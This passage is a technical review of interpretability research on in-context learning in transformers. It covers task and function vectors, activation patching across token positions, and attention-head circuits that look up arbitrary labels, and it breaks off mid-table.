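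Suppose there are two equally likely dice. Die A shows a six half the time, and die B is fair. After one six, the posterior probability of A is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.167) = 0.75, and after two it is 0.9. If the model's state encodes the posterior, it should start halfway between the task vectors for A and B, then move three quarters and then nine tenths of the way towards A. In general, the state at position $t$ should be

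$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_k \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t}, \qquad \beta_{t,k} \approx P(\text{task } k \mid s_1, \dots, s_t)$$

where $\mu_t$ is the average state at that position, $\theta_k$ is the vector for task $k$, and $\nu_{s_t}$ encodes the current token. The fitted weights $\beta_{t,k}$ closely followed the true posterior in all three settings. The fit was good in most layers but worse in the last ones, where the effects of task and token no longer simply add.

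Yan and colleagues then replaced the task part of the state with a random mixture of the three vectors. For Markov chains, the KL divergence between the model's predictions and those of the chosen mixture fell from 0.23 to 0.06. When they assigned the vectors to the wrong tasks, the divergence was between 0.14 and 0.20. The model's predictions therefore depend on the weight given to each task, not merely on a change in the right region of its state.

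Yan and colleagues found clear task vectors for linear regression in a 16-layer model. This seems to conflict with the results of Yang, Lin and colleagues, who found none in models with five or six layers. The number of tasks may explain the difference. A model trained on three regression rules can store a vector for each, but a model that gets new regression weights in every prompt has no fixed set of tasks to store vectors for.

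The account does not extend to a fourth setting, in which each task was a particular string of 20 balanced brackets, with the brackets scattered among random tokens. The model predicted almost optimally, but its state did not settle towards one value per task. Instead, the state tracked the whole string of brackets so far. A fixed task vector would not include the model's place in the string, which the model needs to predict the next bracket.

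### Tasks outside the training set

A posterior over known tasks cannot represent a new rule. Yan and colleagues tested how models handle one by training them on three common tasks, which made up 90% of the data, and a varying number of rare ones. When there were few rare tasks, the models treated a new task as a mixture of known ones. When there were many, the models estimated the new rule from the prompt, and their state moved in directions almost perpendicular to the common tasks' vectors.

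In a space with many dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular, so this geometry means little on its own. The researchers therefore removed each set of directions and measured how much of the benefit of context the model lost:

| Setting | Task-vector directions removed: common tasks | Task-vector directions removed: new tasks | Other directions removed: common tasks | Other directions removed: new tasks |
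|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |

A loss above 100% means the model did worse than it would have without context. Removing random directions caused a loss of no more than 3%. The researchers found the "other" directions by optimisation, so the usual caution about trained directions applies, but the near-zero effect on common tasks makes general damage an unlikely explanation.

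If a researcher builds task vectors from familiar tasks and finds no trace of a new task along them, the model may still have inferred the new rule and stored it elsewhere.

### Checks in pretrained models

Yan and colleagues looked for the same geometry in 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used 12 of Todd and colleagues' word tasks, plus versions with an unnatural change to the input or the answer. With more demonstrations, the states for ordinary tasks moved towards the matching task vector, while those for altered tasks stayed nearly perpendicular to all the task vectors. Gemma-3-4B did not follow the usual pattern across layers. They did not intervene on these states, so the separate roles of the two sets of directions remain untested in pretrained models. It is also a guess that the altered tasks were absent from training.

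In a further test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct received between 0 and 128 statements by one of three invented characters. The weight on the right character's vector rose from one third to 0.95, as a posterior should, but the true posterior can't be calculated here, so the match is only qualitative.

In *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), Han, Song and colleagues tracked how task vectors form during training. A small transformer trained on several kinds of sparse regression used the same method for tasks whose states overlapped, and developed a separate method for each task only once their states had separated. They also found a link between separation and accuracy in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 models with up to 70 billion parameters, and during the training of OLMo-7B. Fine-tuning the early layers could improve accuracy more than fine-tuning the late ones, as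 one would expect if identifying the task is often the harder part.

The circuit that Gibson and colleagues traced and the training loss that Yang, Lin and colleagues proposed have so far worked only in small models on synthetic data. A direct test of the circuit in a language model would be to find the MLPs that read a function vector and check whether they, rather than the attention heads, limit how many tasks the model can tell apart and perform.

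## Tasks spread over many token positions

On some tasks, a language model answers well when given demonstrations but badly when given only a vector taken from the final token. The model may store the task information at many token positions without gathering it in one place. It might store a copy of the whole rule at each demonstration, or a different part of the rule at each one. It might also work out each part of the task only when it reaches the part of the answer that needs it. There is some evidence for each possibility, on different tasks.

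### Vectors that form just before the answer

Li and colleagues found much the same readable task information at all the formatting tokens, but copying activations reliably restored the task only at the final colon, just before the answer. A probe trained on the other formatting tokens of Gemma V3 27B identified the task at the final colon with 100% accuracy for most tasks and 75% for list operations such as reversing the order of words. Guessing would have been right about 3% of the time. So either the final colon holds something beyond what the probe reads, or later layers can use the information only from there. In Qwen3 models, the final colon's vector had some effect even when the researchers inserted it at other formatting tokens, which favours the first explanation for those models.

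The vector generally improved as the researchers increased the number of demonstrations from 0 to 32. On 12 of 14 simple tasks in Gemma V3, its accuracy stayed close to few-shot accuracy. The two exceptions were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. For example, the colour count for "snake, gold, indigo" is "two". With 32 demonstrations, the vector recovered less than half of the few-shot accuracy on these two tasks in all three model sizes. It did work for giving the length of a word and for picking out the colour in a list, so numbers and lists are not obstacles in themselves.

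Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to track intermediate results, and that the model does not condense this process into one vector. The insertion method could also cause the failure, since overwriting the state at the final colon would delete any count the model had begun there by the middle layers. But adding a function vector instead of overwriting the state did not solve the problem either.

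### Answers with several parts

The final token has a special role in most of these experiments because the answer is a single word. Li and colleagues also tested longer answers. One task combined antonyms, capital cities and French translation, so that "upper, Greece, artists" gives "lower, Athens, artistes". The vector from the final colon produced the first word, but the model then usually stopped following the task. The vector's effect lasted longer on some tasks that apply one operation throughout, such as reversing a list.

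The model encoded the later parts of the task at the commas. The researchers took the state at a comma in a few-shot prompt, such as the one before the capital city, and inserted it at the same comma while the model answered without demonstrations. The next word was then correct 20% to 46% of the time, depending on the model. When they inserted a vector from the colon at that comma instead, the next word was correct less than 1% of the time. The comma's vector also encoded only one part of the answer, and accuracy on any remaining parts was below 2%.

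Tikhonov and colleagues found the same pattern in a more realistic task. They gave Llama-3-8B advertisements for cars and asked for three facts in JSON, a format for structured data: `{"color":"red","city":"Sydney","model":"Cullinan"}`. They compared a conventional vector, from the arrow before the answer, with vectors from matching tokens inside the answer to the last demonstration. These are the average probabilities of the correct next token over 100 advertisements:

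| Next token | No vector | Vector from the arrow | Vector from the matching token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| the car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| the city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| the car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The vector from the arrow made almost no difference. The rows for "color", "city" and "model" are weak evidence for task vectors at the other tokens. These words are the same in every demonstration, so the copied state might just contain the next word. The car's colour is better evidence. In one example, the state before "green" in the demonstration made the language model write "gray" for a grey car, so it must have encoded something like "give the colour", not the answer itself. In the same example, the states before the city and the car's model did not produce the colour.

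A model has little need to store all three instructions at the arrow, because when it reaches the comma in an ordinary few-shot prompt, its attention heads can attend to the demonstrations again to determine what comes next. The zero-shot test removes the demonstrations, so a vector from the arrow would have to contain instructions that the model normally retrieves later. The model could therefore still have a compact representation of each instruction even though that vector fails.

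Task information can also matter at the tokens of the query. The task operator of Xiong and colleagues rescales and shifts attention outputs at many positions, which let them leave out one kind of position at a time. In Qwen3-4B, accuracy on three tasks was:

| Where the operator acts | Uppercase | Reverse | Deduplicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template, input and output tokens | 100% | 39% | 17% |
| Template and output tokens | 100% | 9% | 11% |
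| Template and input tokens | 100% | 18% | 2% |
| Template tokens only | 100% | 8% | 9% |
| (eight demonstrations, no operator) | 100% | 44% | 24% |

The template tokens, which are the fixed text around the query, are enough for putting a word in capitals, the kind of task on which single vectors do well. Reversing a sequence depends most on the input tokens, and deduplication depends most on the output tokens. Intervening on the input tokens without the output tokens made deduplication worse than intervening on the template alone, so the contributions do not simply add up.

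### Patching all the demonstrations at once

Cheng and Zhang looked for task information earlier in the prompt, at the five demonstrations. They replaced activations in prompts for one task, the target, with averages from ten prompts for another task, the source. A patch succeeded if the model then gave the answer that the source task required. With capitals as the source and repeating a word ("cat" → "cat cat") as the target, patching layer 8 of Llama-3.2-3B gave, over 50 prompts:

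| Activations replaced | Success |
|---|---|
| All demonstration tokens | 96% |
| Output tokens of all demonstrations | 94% |
| Input tokens of all demonstrations | 0% |

The task information that matters at this layer is therefore at the output tokens. Success on this pair varied with the layer. It was 15% at layer 4, 60% at layer 10 and 10% at layer 16. By layer 16, attention heads have probably moved the information towards the final token, so a change at the demonstrations comes too late. Three other small models showed the same effect at a similar relative depth, with success between 40% and 90%.

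Most pairs of tasks behaved differently. Of the 56 pairs, 43 scored zero and seven reached 50% or more. The scores Cheng and Zhang list for each pair average about 12%, which is below their reported mean of 16.7%.

Many of the zeros are weak evidence about the model, because the queries came from the target task and the source task often can't be applied to them. When the source task was doubling a number, the patch scored 0% on all seven targets, but their queries were words or letter patterns, which have no double. The 100% score for patching capitalisation into the number-doubling prompts is also weak evidence, because capitalising a number leaves it unchanged and the model presumably had only to repeat the query. Still, some failures look real. An adjective such as "happy" has both an antonym and a sentiment, yet patching from sentiment to antonyms succeeded only 6% of the time, and patching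 from antonyms to sentiment never succeeded.

### Why patching one position failed

Cheng and Zhang patched the last demonstration, the first token of the query and a separator, one position at a time. When these patches failed, they concluded that task encoding is fundamentally distributed. But they did not patch the final token, where Hendel and colleagues had made models switch tasks despite conflicting demonstrations, so their result is not evidence against a task vector there.

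The patch at the last demonstration left the other four demonstrations unchanged. If each demonstration adds one unit of support for its rule, the old rule still leads by four to one after the patch, and the model keeps following it. The same activation might have been enough if the researchers had removed the other four demonstrations. At the first token of the query, a patch in the early layers also overwrites the word that the model has to process.

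Competition between the old and new tasks might also explain an apparent threshold in how many positions must be replaced. Using three task pairs that worked well, Cheng and Zhang replaced random subsets of the roughly 19 output tokens. Replacing up to seven had almost no effect, replacing ten succeeded 10% of the time and replacing all of them succeeded 90% of the time. They infer that every output position contributes necessary information. But zeroing the last demonstration's final token left accuracy at 100%, so at least that one isn't necessary. Both results would fit if the positions made similar contributions that add up, because the answer would then change only when support for the new task exceeded support for the old one.

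A simple majority vote doesn't explain all the results, though. It predicts that the model will switch tasks once the patch covers three of the five demonstrations, but patches from source prompts with three demonstrations never succeeded. Unpatched tokens, such as the inputs and separators, may have further supported the old task.

The null result shows that neither the last demonstration's final token nor the query's first token holds a vector strong enough to override the rest of the prompt. To test Hendel and colleagues' account, a researcher would have to patch the final token of the same prompts in the middle layers.

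### Output templates or rules

Cheng and Zhang argue that the output tokens encode templates, such as "one word" or "a word, a separator and a word", and not abstract rules. On this view, a patch succeeds only if the source and target templates are compatible. They tested it with pairs of tasks that differ mainly in format:

| Source | Target | Success |
|---|---|---|
| "CAT" | "CAT." | 0% |
| length as "5" | length as "five" | 0% |
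| "cat cat" | "cat, cat" | 90% |
| "positive" or "negative" | "good" or "bad" | 100% |
| "positive" or "negative" | "+" or "−" | 55% |

The first two rows are weaker evidence for the template view than they seem. Both versions of each task follow the same rule, so a patch that transferred only the abstract rule would not change the format. The model would still write "CAT." with its full stop, which the researchers would count as a failure, so we would expect 0% in this case too. If anything, a patch that carried a template should have removed the full stop.

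The third row is better evidence that format can transfer, because the patch removed the comma. In the fourth row, the patch succeeded if the model answered with the source's labels. Cheng and Zhang take this as a sign of an abstract template for sentiment, but the patched activations may simply have carried the words "positive" and "negative".

Another test used a task in which the model repeats a word a given number of times. Patches from the ordinary repetition task scored 100% when the number was two and 0% when it was three or four. Cheng and Zhang conclude that the template specifies the exact number of output tokens. But when the number is two, both tasks have the same answer, so the model would score 100% even if the patch did nothing. Cheng and Zhang also found no significant correlation between success and the difference in token counts.

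Some rules did transfer. With word length as the source and capitals as the target, the model answered all ten test prompts with the correct letter count. A template for "a single number" would not determine which number to write, so the output tokens evidently carry some information about the rule as well as the format, at least for this pair.

### Rules that no single demonstration determines

One demonstration is often enough to identify a familiar task. For example, "Japan is Tokyo" strongly suggests that the task is to name capital cities. But when the task is to label words by length, "cat is 0" and "monkeys is 1" show only that the label changes somewhere between three and seven letters, and each further demonstration can narrow the range. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* compares these two kinds of task. It calls the state at the final token a global task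 vector and the states at the label tokens local task vectors.

When the researchers erased the label tokens in a capital-city prompt one by one, accuracy held until they had erased all of them. In the word-length task, accuracy fell gradually. This is consistent with each label token in the capital-city prompt holding much the same rule, while each one in the word-length prompt adds a different piece of evidence.

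To test sufficiency, they copied the global vector into a zero-shot prompt, and the local vectors, all at once, into a prompt with other demonstrations and random labels. The next table averages their scores for LLaMA-7B over five knowledge tasks and five categorisation settings. "One prompt" means the vector came from a single prompt, and "averaged" means it was a mean over many prompts.

| Tasks | Demonstrations | Global, one prompt | Global, averaged | Local, one prompt | Local, averaged |
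|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Categorisation | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

Local vectors do better in both rows. Their advantage on categorisation is modest, since guessing between 0 and 1 would score 0.50, and part of it may come from the prompts. A prompt with random labels still shows the model that the answer should be 0 or 1, while a bare query does not. With the global vector, the model often answered with some other token, which counted as an error. Inserting the global vector into the random-label prompt would have been a fairer comparison.

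The pattern varies between models. In Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA tuned for conversation, the averaged global vector scored 0.80 on a task that compares two coordinates, while local vectors scored at most 0.57 and the model itself scored 0.58 with 16 demonstrations. According to the paper, neither kind of vector works consistently across tasks and models.

Patching the label tokens worked best in layers 6 to 10, and patching the final token worked best in layers 12 to 15. Cheng and Zhang's patches worked only in a narrow range of layers. Together, these results suggest that the task information is at the label tokens first and at the final token later. For knowledge tasks, the local and global accounts can therefore describe successive stages of one process.

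The paper proposes that local vectors converge in knowledge tasks, so that one average can represent them, but remain different and complementary in categorisation. One of its tests fits this poorly. When the researchers replaced every local vector in a prompt with the average over its label tokens, LLaMA-7B's accuracy fell to zero on all five knowledge tasks, but only to between 0.38 and 0.66 on categorisation. This is probably because the state at "Tokyo" still contains a lot of information about Tokyo, and averaging it with the state at "Ottawa" garbles both, whereas categorisation has only two labels to mix. The test therefore doesn't isolate the part of the state that encodes the rule.

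Even if a model needs several demonstrations to infer a threshold, it could in principle combine the evidence and store the result, which is one number, in a single vector at the final token. The low scores for global vectors suggest that LLaMA-7B doesn't do this reliably, or that the result works only when the demonstrations are still in the prompt.

### Large differences between models

Most of these studies test a handful of models. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested function vectors and hidden-state task vectors on 11 simple tasks in up to 36 models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The tasks were antonyms, the past tense, capital cities and translation between English and four other languages. For each combination of model and task, they compared the accuracy on bare queries after inserting a vector with the accuracy of an ordinary prompt with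 five demonstrations. The table gives the share of combinations in which the vector recovered at least a given fraction of the few-shot accuracy:

| Method | Half | Three quarters | 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, standard settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Hidden-state task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

All three rows use the best layer for each combination. For the second row, the researchers also tried eight sizes for the set of heads and eight strengths for the vector, and kept the highest score on 50 test words. This favours the second method over the other two and probably overstates how well it would do on new words. Even so, the function vector fell short of 90% recovery in almost half the combinations, on tasks that earlier work had chosen because they suit the method.

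The best settings varied widely. In Mistral-7B v0.3, the vector for capital cities had little effect until it included 128 of the model's 1,024 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. Todd and colleagues had used only 20 heads in Llama 2 7B, which also has 1,024. Across models, translation from English needed more heads than translation into English. So a few heads carry the task only for some combinations of model and task.

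Hidden-state vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters in which they were tested. Training after pretraining, such as instruction tuning, tended to help function vectors and weaken hidden-state vectors. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' depth, number of heads, vocabulary and other features, but found no clear pattern that explained the differences.

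### Failures of the task, the model or the method

When a task vector fails, changing only the task, the model or the method can help locate the reason. If the failure persists across models and methods, the task is the most likely cause. If the same method works on the same task in other models, the model is a factor. If another method works on that task in the same model, the first method caused the failure.

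Task vectors fail on answers that combine several tasks because of the task's structure. In both Gemma V3 and Qwen3, vectors from the final colon tend to cover only the first part of the answer, and function vectors in Qwen3 have the same limitation. The proposed rank-one limit on tasks that swap inputs and outputs would also come from task structure, if it holds in language models.

In Li and colleagues' results, whether hidden-state vectors work for English-to-French translation depends on the model. The vectors recovered less than half of the few-shot accuracy in all three sizes of Qwen3 they tested, but the same method worked in Gemma V3. The same is true of choosing the first word in a list of five.

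Li and colleagues also could not get function vectors to work in Gemma V3 at all, even on tasks where hidden-state vectors succeeded. They suspect that the vectors were too weak, because the residual stream in these models grows large in later layers. This is plausible, since Da Silva and colleagues restored performance in many of their models by adjusting the vector's strength.

Xiong and colleagues' results warn against blaming the task too soon. These are the accuracies for removing duplicates:

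| Model | Demonstrations | Hidden-state vector | Function vector | Task operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 77% | 9% | 57% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 2% | 2% | 28% |

In Llama, the two single-vector methods do badly on this task, but the operator recovers most of the few-shot accuracy, so the problem there is the method rather than the task. In Qwen3, a function vector alone recovers much of the accuracy. Single vectors also do badly at counting colours and fruits in both Gemma V3 and Qwen3, which suggests that this task itself resists extraction. But Xiong and colleagues did not test their operator on counting, so the method could be the problem here too.

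## How models look up arbitrary labels in the prompt

A model can already tell pleasant sentences from unpleasant ones, but if the demonstrations label the pleasant ones "foo" and the unpleasant ones "bar", it needs the prompt to know which label goes with which kind. A vector from the final token did poorly on similar tasks, in which LLaMA-7B had to sort strings or numbers into categories called 0 and 1.

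### Recognising a task or learning a mapping

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish task recognition, which means picking out a familiar task, from task learning, which means picking up a new mapping from inputs to labels. A model that only recognises tasks uses the demonstrated inputs and labels but ignores which label goes with which input:

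$$p(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

They tested each ability on 16 classification datasets with GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models. They isolated recognition by assigning the labels at random, and learning by replacing the labels with numbers, letters or symbols and changing which one stood for which label in every prompt. With random labels, accuracy hardly changed with model size or the number of demonstrations, and even models with 350 million parameters did 5 to 10 points better than guessing. With arbitrary labels, small models did poorly, but the largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 demonstrations to match their accuracy with the real labels.

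*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei, Wei and colleagues, 2023) found a similar effect of model size when the labels in the demonstrations were swapped, so that good reviews were labeled "negative". Small models kept answering according to the labels' usual meanings, while large models could follow the demonstrations.

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for the attention heads behind each ability. Let $a$ be a head's output at the final token, $w_y$ the unembedding vector of label $y$, and $P$ the projection onto the space that the labels' unembedding vectors span. If the right answer is $y^*$, the head's scores are

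$$\text{recognition} = \lVert Pa \rVert, \qquad \text{learning} = \frac{\text{mean}_{y' \neq y^*}\; a \cdot (w_{y^*} - w_{y'})}{\lVert Pa \rVert}$$

A head has a high recognition score if it writes strongly in the directions that affect the labels' logits, whichever label it favours. It has a high learning score if its output in those directions favours the right label over the others.

The researchers removed the top 3% of heads on each score from Llama 3 8B and averaged the results over seven datasets. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that belonged to the task's label set fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Part of this drop follows from how the score is defined, since it selects the heads that write most strongly towards the labels. Without the learning heads, that share fell by only about 10% while accuracy fell by about 30%, so a model can lose the mapping from inputs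 to labels and still answer from the label set.

Yang, Cho and Inoue then replaced the labels with numbers, such as 0 for "negative", and removed the same heads. Removing the learning heads did about as much harm as before, but removing the recognition heads now did little harm. They attribute this to the change in labels. That can't be the whole explanation, because recognition heads identified using film reviews also mattered in the Llama models for datasets with quite different labels, such as "true" and "false".

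The recognition heads attend to the label tokens more than other heads do. The learning heads attend mainly to the query and are usually in earlier layers. The query alone doesn't show that 0 stands for "negative", so when labels are arbitrary, the learning heads probably identify the query's class and other heads connect that class to a label.

### A three-step circuit for classification

Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024) had already proposed how a model might make that connection in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*. The model gathers a summary of each text at the token just before the label, usually a colon. Attention heads then copy the summary to the label token, where it is combined with the label. At the final token, other heads find the label tokens whose stored summaries resemble the query and copy their labels.

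To test this, they cut the attention routes for each step in every layer of Llama 3 8B. With four demonstrations, the intact model averaged 68.6% on six classification datasets. The table gives the change in percentage points:

| Route cut | Change in accuracy | Same number of random routes cut |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration text to the token before its label | −30.6 | −1.6 |
| Query text to the final token | −28.4 | −0.6 |
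| Token before the label to the label token | −3.4 | −0.2 |
| Label tokens to the final token | −10.2 | −0.1 |

Removing the demonstrations lowered the score by 17.9 points. Cutting the route from the label tokens lowered it by less, so the demonstrations must also help by other routes. Cutting off the demonstration texts lowered it by more than removing the demonstrations did, which suggests that the cut damaged the model's activations as well as removing information.

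The small effect in the third row is a problem for the proposed copying step. The effect may be small because label tokens can get information from the sentence directly rather than through the colon, as Gao and Gao later found in other models. The datasets also had meaningful labels, so the model could answer partly from the meaning of "positive" and "negative". Gao and Gao mostly avoided this by using invented labels.

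### A key and a value at each label token

Gao and Gao propose that attention heads find a label token by its keys, which encode the class of the preceding sentence, and then copy its values, which encode the label. For example, a label token's key might encode "pleasant" and its value "foo".

The margin measures how strongly the model favours the right label over the other. It is the natural logarithm of the right label's probability minus the natural logarithm of the other label's probability, in units called nats. At a margin of 0 the two labels are equally likely, and each additional nat multiplies the odds of the right label by about 2.7. A change of −2 nats therefore divides the odds by about 7.

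To separate keys from values, they made pairs of prompts that were identical except for one part, then patched activations from one prompt into the other. In Qwen3-4B they patched the label tokens' keys or values in the eight heads that read them most selectively:

| Change to the demonstrations | Effect of the whole change | Patching only the values | Patching only the keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two labels exchanged throughout | −7.18 | −2.16 | +0.56 |
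| One sentence replaced by one of the other class | −2.87 | +0.10 | −0.55 |

Exchanging the labels affects the answer through the values, and changing a sentence does so through the keys. When the new sentence belonged to the same class as the old one, the margin changed by only 0.08 nats, and no patch moved it by more than 0.06 nats. The keys therefore affect the answer through the sentence's class, not its wording.

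Patching the label tokens' keys and values in every layer exactly reproduced the effect of exchanging the labels in all three models, but this is not evidence for the circuit. The two prompts differ only in their labels, so the same patch would do the same in any transformer, even an untrained one. Patching only the label tokens' values in layers 21 to 29 still reproduced 86% of the effect in Qwen.

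The evidence for the role of keys is less complete. Eight heads account for only a fifth of the effect of changing a sentence. Patching at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 reproduced −2.35 of the −2.87 nats. The paper's main text attributes this to keys, but its table of effects lists keys and values together. In SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, changing a sentence moved the margin by only 0.33 and 0.23 nats, respectively. The Llama experiment located the effect in the middle layers but did not separate keys from values. The evidence for a separate role for keys therefore comes mainly from Qwen.

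In Qwen, the heads that bring the class to the label token are in layers 10 to 23. No single head accounts for more than 5% of the effect, but the top twenty together account for 64–92%. Removing six of the named heads had no more effect than removing six random heads from the same layers.

A model can learn a new mapping from class to label, but only if it already represents the class. The models never learned labels that depended on whether a word had an even number of letters, on its third letter, or on rules about digits, however many demonstrations the prompt contained. When Gao and Gao added a class direction by hand, both at the label tokens that matched the query's class and at the query, accuracy on the parity task rose from 50% to 71%. Pan and colleagues had already conceded that task learning might be an advanced form of recognition, and in this circuit the model recognises the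 class but has to learn the label.

### Matching the query to the stored examples

The model also has to identify the class of the query. In Qwen, replacing the query with a sentence of the other class lowered the margin by 1.33 nats. Patching the outputs of two heads, in layers 22 and 23, reproduced 0.53 nats of this drop (40%), while random pairs from the same layers reproduced less than 0.05. In SmolLM3 and Llama, more heads contribute to this step.

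About ninety upper-layer heads, which Gao and Gao call readers, then copy the matching labels to the final arrow. They work like induction heads, but match a class instead of a repeated token. Removing twenty readers, chosen on one set of prompts and tested on another, lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.02. No single reader accounted for more than 0.09 nats.

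To measure how much information passes through the readers, the researchers changed the class of one demonstration's sentence and patched only the outputs of twenty readers from the changed prompt into the original:

| Model | Labels | Whole change | Through twenty readers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | zorp/quil | −1.80 | −1.08 | 60% |
| Qwen3-4B | foo/bar | −0.95 | −0.54 | 57% |
| SmolLM3-3B | zorp/quil | −2.05 | −2.16 | 105% |
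| SmolLM3-3B | foo/bar | −1.30 | −1.52 | 117% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | zorp/quil | −1.92 | −0.86 | 45% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | foo/bar | −0.86 | −0.46 | 54% |

Patching sixteen random heads moved the margin by at most 0.11 nats in SmolLM3 and 0.16 in Llama. A share above 100% means other components normally push the margin in the opposite direction.

Gao and Gao suggest that the model needs many readers because each one's output is weak. No head in Qwen directly contributes more than 0.2 nats to the margin. But weakness can't be the only reason, because amplifying a few readers doesn't make up for losing the rest. When they removed seventeen of the twenty readers, multiplying the output of the other three by four reduced the loss only from 0.89 to 0.46 nats with zorp/quil and from 0.50 to 0.44 with foo/bar. The removed readers must carry information that the other three lack.

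They also tried to predict how much attention a reader pays to matching labels. Suppose $n$ of the $N$ label tokens match the query, and the head gives each match a score $L$ and each other label a score of 0. If the prompt's first token has score $s$ and all remaining tokens together contribute $r$, the softmax gives the matching labels a total share of

$$m = \frac{n\,e^{L}}{n\,e^{L} + (N - n) + r + e^{s}}$$

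The formula follows from the definition of softmax, so the test is whether $L$ and the sum $r + e^{s}$ stay the same for a given head when the prompt changes. Values fitted on prompts with twelve demonstrations predicted the share for prompts with one demonstration per class, with a median error of 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama. For eighteen demonstrations, the errors were 0.15 and 0.13, above the limit of 0.07 that the researchers had set in advance. Almost every head put less attention on the matching labels than predicted. One reader put 18% of its attention on them when there were six and 19% when there were nine, so extra demonstrations mostly divided up a fixed amount.

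### When the lookup switches on

Most text contains no demonstrations, so a model that always copied labels would often be wrong. A head's attention weights have to add up to 1 even when there is nothing useful to copy, so the readers put their unused attention on the first token of the prompt. When four demonstrations had four different labels, one strong reader in Qwen gave that token 91% of its attention.

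Repeated labels open what Gao and Gao call a gate. In Qwen, sixteen heads in early layers detect that a label has occurred before, and later heads carry this signal to the final arrow. The signal lowers the readers' attention score for the first token there, which leaves more attention for the labels. Adding the signal to prompts without repeated labels raised the margin by 0.58 nats, even with the sixteen detecting heads removed. When Gao and Gao also blocked the signal from the twenty readers' attention queries, the margin still rose by 0.43 nats. About a quarter of the effect therefore passes through those queries, which is the route they describe. The share was about a third when the signal was added at double strength.

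The gate varies between models. Llama produced a label for 67% of prompts without repeats, compared with 10% for Qwen. In SmolLM3, removing the repeat-detecting heads raised the margin by 0.90 nats instead of lowering it, apparently because those heads have other functions too. Qwen is the only model for which Gao and Gao claim a link from these heads to the model's answers.

To find out why a gate might develop, they trained small transformers with 3.4 million parameters on an artificial version of the task. No gate formed when looking up a label always gave the right answer. When they made the answer unpredictable in prompts without repeated labels, a gate formed in all four runs that learned the task.

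About two dozen other heads in Qwen, which the paper calls brakes, lower the score of the most recent label, offsetting the readers' preference for label tokens near the end of the prompt. Removing 24 of them raised the margin by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for 24 random heads, but left the model biased towards whichever label came last. In Llama, the increases were 1.90 and 0.12 nats. Gao and Gao had predicted that fine-tuning Qwen on prompts with many demonstrations would strengthen the brakes, but removing the brakes had about the same effect after fine-tuning as before. Removing the readers did about three times as much harm as it had before fine-tuning.

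### Why a dummy query loses the answer

Ignoring the gate and the brakes, the lookup computes roughly

$$\hat y = \sum_i \alpha\big(c(x), c_i\big)\, y_i$$

where $c(x)$ is the class of the query, $c_i$ is the class stored at label token $i$, and $y_i$ is the label there. The weights depend on the query, so this sum can't serve as the $\theta$ in $f(x; \theta)$, which has to be the same for every query.

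In the circuit that Gao and Gao describe, the full mapping, such as "pleasant means foo, unpleasant means bar", stays at the label tokens, and the final arrow receives only the label that the readers select. Mathematically, a vector could encode the full mapping.

A state taken after the readers have acted on the dummy query "The soup was cold" would therefore favour "bar" for every new query. That answer would be right half the time if there were equal numbers of pleasant and unpleasant queries. A state taken before the readers act would contain neither label, and the new prompt would have no label tokens for them to read.

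Averaging over many dummy queries would mix "foo" and "bar" equally. The average could encode which labels are allowed but not when to use each. That might be enough for "positive" and "negative", because the model can choose between them by their meaning. In line with this, Yang, Cho and Inoue found that vectors built from recognition heads restored most classification accuracy in prompts without demonstrations, while vectors built from learning heads were less effective in most models. Gao and Gao did not insert task vectors, so the prediction for "foo" and "bar" remains untested.

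The label tokens apparently do not need to keep every detail of their examples. In *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) had LLaMA-7B label strings 1 if they had more than five characters and 0 otherwise. Removing information about string length from the label tokens reduced accuracy when done in early layers but had little effect in the middle ones, where a key that meant "long" or "short" would be enough. But the removal preserved information about the label, and in this task the label always matches "long" or "short", so the experiment can't distinguish a stored class from the label itself.

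### Both mechanisms in one prompt

Gao and Gao say their account covers "label retrieval and function selection", but all their prompts require the model to choose a label already in the prompt, and none requires an antonym or a translation. They also call the signal that carries the query's class "the same kind of object" as a function vector. The comparison is loose, because their signal changes with the query's class, while a function vector is an average that is the same for all queries.

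Their experiment with meaningful labels is more informative about whether looking up labels competes with knowledge from training. They labelled sentences about animals and food with the words "animal" and "food", then exchanged the two words in every demonstration. With the natural labels, the demonstrations and the meanings of the words favour the same answer. With exchanged labels, they favour opposite answers. If $R$ is the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations and $P$ the part that follows word meaning, then

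$$M_{\text{natural}} = R + P, \qquad M_{\text{exchanged}} = R - P$$

so $R$ is half the sum of the two margins and $P$ is half the difference. For four sizes of Qwen3, averaged over four such pairs of classes, the results in nats were:

| Parameters | Natural labels | Exchanged labels | $R$ | $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
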